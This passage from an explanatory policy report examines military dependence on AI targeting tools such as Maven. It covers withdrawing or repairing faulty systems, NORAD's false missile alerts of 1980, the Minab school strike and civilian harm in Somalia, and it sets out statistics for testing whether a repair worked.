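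The war also increased the Pentagon's reliance on Maven as Hegseth's deadline for removing Claude approached. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reports that classified use rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to begin replacing the Anthropic products in use against Iran.

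### Staying with a failing choice

Even when a force has the people and software to withdraw a system, the officials who chose it may not want to. Barry Staw tested this kind of reluctance in a 1976 experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. He asked 240 business students to play an executive splitting research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division would receive the first $10 million, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well and others that it had done badly, and asked them all how much of another $20 million it should get.

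Students who had themselves chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other groups gave the chosen division roughly $9 million. Staw argued that people invest more in a failing choice to show themselves and others that it was right. Psychologists call this "escalation of commitment", which is unrelated to the escalation of a conflict.

The students may have had a better reason, since a division that is losing money might need more research, and nothing in the exercise proved that further spending would fail. Michael Bowen made this objection in 1987, arguing that many supposed errors of this kind are difficult decisions made on ambiguous evidence. In 2012, Dustin Sleesman and colleagues combined several decades of studies and found that people do become more likely to persist when they were responsible for the first choice or have already spent money.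 Bowen's objection still matters for false alarms, because an official who hears of three in a month may reasonably wonder whether the system is failing or the three happened by chance.

Most of these studies used students and imaginary money, and none tested whether officers would withdraw a military AI system. Staw and two colleagues followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and reported in 1997 that banks were more willing to recognise and write off bad loans after senior managers had left. Officers usually change posts every two or three years, so by the time a fault becomes clear, the person responsible for the system may not be the one who chose it. That should make withdrawal easier than in Staw's experiment. But the officer who chose it may have been promoted and now be the successor's superior, a situation the students did not face.

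Armed forces probably show some of this persistence too, but the studies give no basis for estimating how much. The resistance to removing Claude is not an example of it, because those users thought Claude was the best model available and the order gave them no evidence that it was failing.

### When reliance is reasonable

People who resist withdrawing a system may be right. In the earlier example of a very bad year at the naval base, the software missed 3 of 10 missiles and raised 10 false alarms. Suppose the present crew, working by hand, would miss 5 missiles and raise 4 false alarms. Suppose also that each missile that gets through kills 50 sailors, and that one false alarm in 100 leads the crew to shoot down an airliner with 150 people aboard. Each false alarm then causes an average of 1.5 deaths.

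Lives saved by withdrawing the software: 6 × 1.5 = 9

Lives lost by withdrawing the software: 2 × 50 = 100

The base should keep the software that year, despite its false alarms. In a year without any missiles, withdrawing it would save the same 9 lives without causing any deaths. The case for relying on the system therefore depends heavily on how likely an attack is. People who got used to it in wartime may go on defending it after an attack has become less likely.

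The result also depends on when somebody makes the comparison. Suppose that three years earlier, when the crew plotted tracks every day, they would have missed only 3 missiles without the software, the same number as with it. Withdrawing the software then would have caused no extra misses. The software has not improved since, but the crew has become worse at working without it. An official who compares the two today will correctly conclude that the base needs the software, and each further year of reliance will strengthen that conclusion.

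The Pentagon accepted that a sudden withdrawal could do harm. The March memo allowed exemptions for critical work where "no viable alternative exists", and any unit requesting one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The military also kept using Claude in a war after calling it an unacceptable risk to its supply chain.

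No one yet knows how much harm a sudden withdrawal does. Nobody has published a count of threats that American forces missed because they had lost Claude. The 2003 restrictions on Patriot crews are no guide, because no attack tested them. Opinions of the replacements also vary. One contractor complained in March that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, often gave different answers to the same question. Michael said in September that Maven's users found Grok much faster than Claude and liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better. A model's speed and popularity do not show how often it raises false alarms.

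### Keeping a way out

The naval base could keep its manual skills by having two sailors plot tracks by hand for one watch a week, without seeing the software's labels. The software would stay on for everybody else, so the base would be no less protected. An officer could then compare the two sets of tracks to see how many objects the sailors can follow and how often they are wrong. A commander needs both figures before deciding whether to switch the software off. The exercise would take some working hours, and commanders who are short of staff will be tempted to cancel it.

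Drills cannot preserve the manual fallback at a headquarters that handles 5,000 recommendations a day, because 20 people cannot be trained to do the work of 1,000. The headquarters can decide in advance which 100 targets a day its staff would continue to work on by hand if the system were withdrawn, and tell the people who schedule the aircraft what to expect.

For the software itself, the best protection is a second model that officials have already certified and that regularly processes a sample of the same work. Michael now calls the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake and wants several companies on the same terms. Using several models costs more, because each one needs testing and any update may disrupt the programs connected to it. It also protects better against losing a supplier than against error, because models trained on similar data may raise the same false alarms.

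Contracts can also help a force withdraw a system. The force needs terms such as a period of continued service while it changes over, help from the supplier, and copies of its prompts, logs and workflows in a form that another company can use. The White House memorandum of June 2026 aims to stop suppliers from withdrawing systems against the military's wishes. It tells agencies to make sure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that the forces depend on. It also orders them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions lasting no more than a year. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts, told Breaking Defense that she was still waiting to see how the new policy would be written into contract clauses (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, 2026).

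Withdrawing a system also requires knowing where it is used. On 9 July, more than four months after the original order, the Air Force Research Laboratory formally told contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems and report back by 1 August. A programme office could keep a record of where models are used from the start by requiring suppliers to name every model in a product and report each change.

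## How a faulty system is repaired while it stays in use

After the false alarm, the naval base left its software on and taped a note about light aircraft to the screen. An organisation that depends on a system usually has to repair it while people are using it, and each repair method can cause a new kind of error.

### Six responses to a false alarm

| Response | Evidence that would justify it | New error it may bring |
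|---|---|---|
| Keep the system and warn its users | Users can recognise the affected cases and have time to check them | Users dismiss a real threat that resembles the known fault |
| Restrict it to some tasks | Tests show that the fault affects only certain tasks, places or targets | People do the remaining tasks badly, or go on using the system for them |
| Raise the threshold | False alarms mostly score lower than real threats | More misses |
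| Repair the data or software | Engineers can reproduce the fault and show that the repair removes it | The repair causes a different fault |
| Suspend it | Nobody knows the cause, another mistake could be grave, and the fallback works | Threats go unreported until the system returns |
| Withdraw it | Repairs have failed, and people or a replacement do better on the same cases | The replacement has faults that nobody has found yet |

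Warning users is quick, but the wording matters. Suppose the software raises ten alarms a year for slow, low objects, and nine are light aircraft and one is an attack drone. An operator who reads "often mislabels light aircraft" and dismisses all ten alarms will miss the drone. From a note that reads "for slow, low objects, ask the harbour tower", the operator would know what to check.

The base could instead stop the software from labelling slow objects and let it label everything else. It would have to confirm from recorded tracks that the software is reliable on faster objects, and the sailors would have to identify the slow ones themselves, which they have hardly practised for three years. A restriction can also be so broad that it amounts to withdrawing the system, as the Patriot crews found in 2003. With a higher threshold, the software would again miss more missiles.

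American forces have no rule that requires them to suspend a targeting system after a disaster. Brian Hudson, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), criticises the Pentagon for speeding up strikes without requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. An automatic pause would prevent the officials who chose the system from delaying its suspension, but it could also halt wartime work that the fault never affected. A narrower rule might suspend only strikes on fixed buildings whose records nobody had checked in the past year.

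### The failed chip of 1980

American officers faced several of these choices within ten days in 1980, when their missile-warning system raised three false alarms. The system used older automation, not AI. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes the first alarm, on 28 May. For six seconds, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed 2,020 missiles. Nobody alerted any forces, but NORAD began looking for the fault.

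In the early hours of 3 June, the same command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and then 200. NORAD staff said they had no sign of a launch, but bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. Hart and Goldwater (1980) found in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The duty officer at the Pentagon then convened a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure that everyone knew there was no attack, but under the standard procedure that conference led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off.

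Programmers quickly added a software check to catch a repeat of the error. NORAD also ran its equipment in its 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault and trace it. On 6 June the fault recurred, the new check failed to stop it, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. The backup lacked some of the displays that officers used to assess an attack in detail. If NORAD had moved to the backup on 3 June, it would have lost those displays three days earlier, but it could have tested the suspect equipment with the lines to the command posts disconnected.

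Investigators traced the false numbers to a failed chip in a device that turned warnings into messages. NORAD checked its lines by constantly sending the command posts a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of those zeros to twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see the false numbers they were sending.

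Replacing the failed chip alone would have left the system open to the same error when another part failed. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a congressional audit, also blamed poor checking of outgoing messages. NORAD added programs to confirm that each message matched the data behind it, and a display of what it was sending. It replaced the message it used to check its lines with one that had no field for the number of missiles. Warnings could now go out only if NORAD's commander released them. Strategic Air Command had told its duty officer to alert the crews at any sign of attack. It changed the instructions so that, under most conditions, the officer would first compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data.

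NORAD opened a separate $16 million test centre, mainly to prevent a repeat of November 1979, when simulated attack data got into the live system. Engineers could test software changes there without any connection to the command posts.

Some of these repairs made a slow response to a real attack more likely. Comparing two sources and getting the commander's approval both take time, and a missile from a nearby submarine leaves very little time. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether officers busy tracing false data would have coped with a real attack that began at the same moment. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a true one.

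In 1985, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, NORAD had dealt with the earlier causes of false alarms, but false events had not stopped. NORAD had planned to replace the computers by 1988, and a June 1986 GAO report, summarised by The IT Law Wiki, described the replacement as "still years away".

### A correction that never reached the target database

In 1980, engineers knew which system they had to repair. This was less clear after the strike on the school in Minab in February 2026. AI was part of the targeting process, but the wrong label came from an old record made by people. An analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note was in an unconnected tool, so it never reached the official target database or the people choosing targets.

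The Pentagon had been trying to replace the database for years. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites the Los Angeles Times' finding that the automated replacement, MARS, was years behind schedule and that at least two other intelligence databases had never been connected to the official one. Commanders could ask analysts to check the intelligence behind a target, but this check was optional, and it is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab.

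Commanders did receive a more general warning. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that databases contained warnings that information about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them to have targets ready for the start of the war. There were also fewer staff who might have objected. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, an account of Bloomberg's investigation, reports that Central Command, which ran the war, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site. A 2018 satellite image of the site already showed a football pitch and markings for children's games.

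Published death tolls range from just over 150 to nearly 200. NDTV reports Bloomberg's figure of more than 150, including at least 123 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Cohen cites Iranian state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* cites the Iranian authorities for a toll of 175, including 168 schoolgirls.

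The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon's inquiry was still unpublished in late October. An investigator submitted a version to Central Command in April. Cohen's sources said the command let only a few officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, even though other commanders were still launching strikes and could have used it. By early July, leaders had also not ordered the usual full review of the intelligence. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review, and blamed the delay on failures going back many years.

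### The dispute over AI's role

Bloomberg's sources said Maven recommended the site for the first day of strikes and some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the system. If so, Maven raised a false alarm, even if it processed the record as designed. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not show that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. Intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target, and officials said confidence in its label as a military site stayed high throughout.

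Former military leaders interviewed for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* think the compound probably came from a target list the United States had compiled over decades. They say reviewers should have checked it again in the day or two before the strike. They also think people failed to use image-recognition software, which could have analyzed anything odd and might have helped.

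Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians. Such mistakes are not new. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argues that it sped up decisions based on that intelligence and left fewer chances to verify it.

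These positions can be reconciled. The wrong label, the ignored warnings and the deadline were human failures, and nobody has produced evidence that Maven malfunctioned. But without such software, the staff could hardly have prepared more than 1,000 targets for the first 24 hours. They might have struck fewer sites or started later, and either would have left more time to look at a photograph of the school.

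### Using AI to check intelligence

Central Command and Palantir responded to the strike partly by expanding what the software does. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in September, they and the Pentagon's Maven office made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, point out inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command also uses more public information about civilian activity and has tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

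The public information could be an improvement because it may be independent of the database. A current map might show a school where the old record shows a naval base. However, Maven cannot correct the official database. If Maven flags a building and an analyst removes it from one strike list, another headquarters could find the old label and propose the same building again. Someone must be assigned to correct the record by a deadline, which evidently did not happen with the analyst's note in 2019.

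A flag from Maven also has to block the target, or commanders could bypass it in the next rush, as they bypassed the warnings they already had before the war. Central Command could make the software keep the block in place until a named person has looked at recent evidence and recorded a reason for keeping the target.

An AI check could reduce errors and still deepen dependence. Suppose a headquarters considers 1,000 targets, of which 10 are wrong. Without the check, reviewers find 4 of the wrong ones and miss 6. With it, the check flags 8 of the 10, and reviewers remove all 8.

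| How people use the check | Targets considered | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|
| No AI check | 1,000 | 6 |
| AI check, with the same human review of everything else | 1,000 | 1.2 |
| AI check, with no human review of unflagged targets | 1,000 | 2 |
| AI check, with no human review of unflagged targets and five times the volume | 5,000 | 10 |

The check is worth having even if people stop examining the targets it does not flag, as long as the number of targets stays the same. If the headquarters uses the time saved to consider five times as many targets, more wrong ones get through than before, although a smaller share of the total is wrong. The reviewers would also be less able to work without the software.

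The last case is a real danger. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says in an interview for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The journalist Katrina Manson thinks the pace is already eroding the military's ability to cross-check the software's output (GZERO Media, 2026).

Mistaken flags add to reviewers' work. If the check also flags 5 per cent of the 990 correct targets, reviewers will receive about 58 flags, of which only 8 are justified. They may begin to dismiss flags, as operators do with other alarms that are usually false. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence even before Palantir added the check, and they will probably trust unflagged targets more now that they have a better reason to.

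### Civilian harm in Somalia

There is little public evidence that better image recognition would prevent misidentification, although Semafor's sources saw it as a safeguard. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions, such as poor weather. The software has changed a great deal since then, and these figures do not measure how well an analyst and Maven perform together.

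*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines whether the early use of Maven in Somalia affected civilians. Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, published the study on 18 November. The Pentagon introduced the software at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. The study reports that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI and finds no evidence that AI reduced it.

The number of strikes that Maven assisted is secret, so the method is a comparison over time, which cannot separate the software's effect from other changes. In March 2017, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes. American strikes became more frequent in 2018 and again in 2019. Civilian harm could have risen for those reasons even if Maven had made each strike more accurate.

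The casualty records are also incomplete. According to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*, Airwars estimates that American strikes in Somalia killed or injured at least 216 civilians between 2007 and May 2025, but stresses that this includes only documented cases. The average is about 12 a year, so one or two badly mistaken strikes could change a comparison between periods. The US military's own figures are much lower. In early 2020, The Intercept reported that the American command for Africa acknowledged only two civilian casualties from hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade.

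Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men, and a third, a labourer named Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected the vehicle and a person wrongly judged it to be a threat. The attack might never have happened without Maven's detection, but the detection itself was not a false alarm.

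The Somalia study gives reason to doubt claims that AI has already made American strikes safer for civilians, but it does not show that AI made them more dangerous. The Pentagon could provide much better evidence by disclosing, for each strike, whether Maven helped identify the target and what investigators later found.

### How long it takes to know whether a repair worked

At the naval base, suppose false alarms come at random, once in 30 days on average. Engineers install a repair, and the next 30 days pass without a false alarm. The probability of a quiet period of t days, when alarms come once in m days on average, is

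e^(−t/m)

With both t and m at 30, there is a 37 per cent chance that a month would pass without a false alarm even if the engineers had fixed nothing.

| Days without a false alarm | Probability if nothing was fixed | Probability if the repair halved the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 37% | 61% |
| 60 | 14% | 37% |
| 90 | 5% | 22% |
| 180 | 0.2% | 5% |

After 90 days without a false alarm, the base has good evidence that the repair helped, but the fault may still be there. If the repair had only halved the rate of false alarms, the chance of going 90 days without one would still be better than one in five. To show with 95 per cent confidence that false alarms now come less than once a year on average, the base would need about three years without one.

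Repairs also look more effective than they are when they follow a bad month. Officials are most likely to order a repair after a cluster of false alarms, and a cluster is partly bad luck. If a system averages one false alarm a month and has just produced three, the expected number for the next month is still one, even if nobody repairs the software.

NORAD would have needed even longer to test its repairs. Its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that faulty computers or communications equipment might send false information two or three times a year, though NORAD had kept no records of such incidents before June 1980. At that rate, officers would have needed 12 to 18 months without an incident before they could be fairly confident that the repairs had helped. The three alarms between 28 May and 6 June came much closer together because one chip was failing intermittently. That estimate assumes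 a steady rate, so it would be misleading for a fault that comes in bursts.

Counting days can also mislead when air traffic varies by season. If 40 light aircraft without transponders pass the base each summer and only 5 each winter, a winter without false alarms is weak evidence that the repair worked. The base should instead count how many such aircraft the repaired software has examined. It should also leave the other settings unchanged during the trial, since a higher alarm threshold could produce the same quiet period by suppressing true alarms along with false ones.

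Engineers can find out much sooner whether a repair has worked by replaying recordings. If the repaired software mislabels none of 60 independent recordings of light aircraft that they did not use in making the repair, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that it mislabels fewer than about 5 per cent of similar cases. They also need to run it on recordings or realistic simulations of missiles to check that the repair has not caused new misses.

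Central Command could test Maven's new checks in a similar way. Analysts could find 60 buildings that have changed from military to civilian use, give the software the buildings' old records and count how many it flags. They should include buildings that are still military, to count false flags, and give the reviewers a realistic deadline. Waiting for a wrong strike to reveal errors would be far worse and could take years. The wrong label at Minab stayed in the database for about ten years before anyone acted on it.
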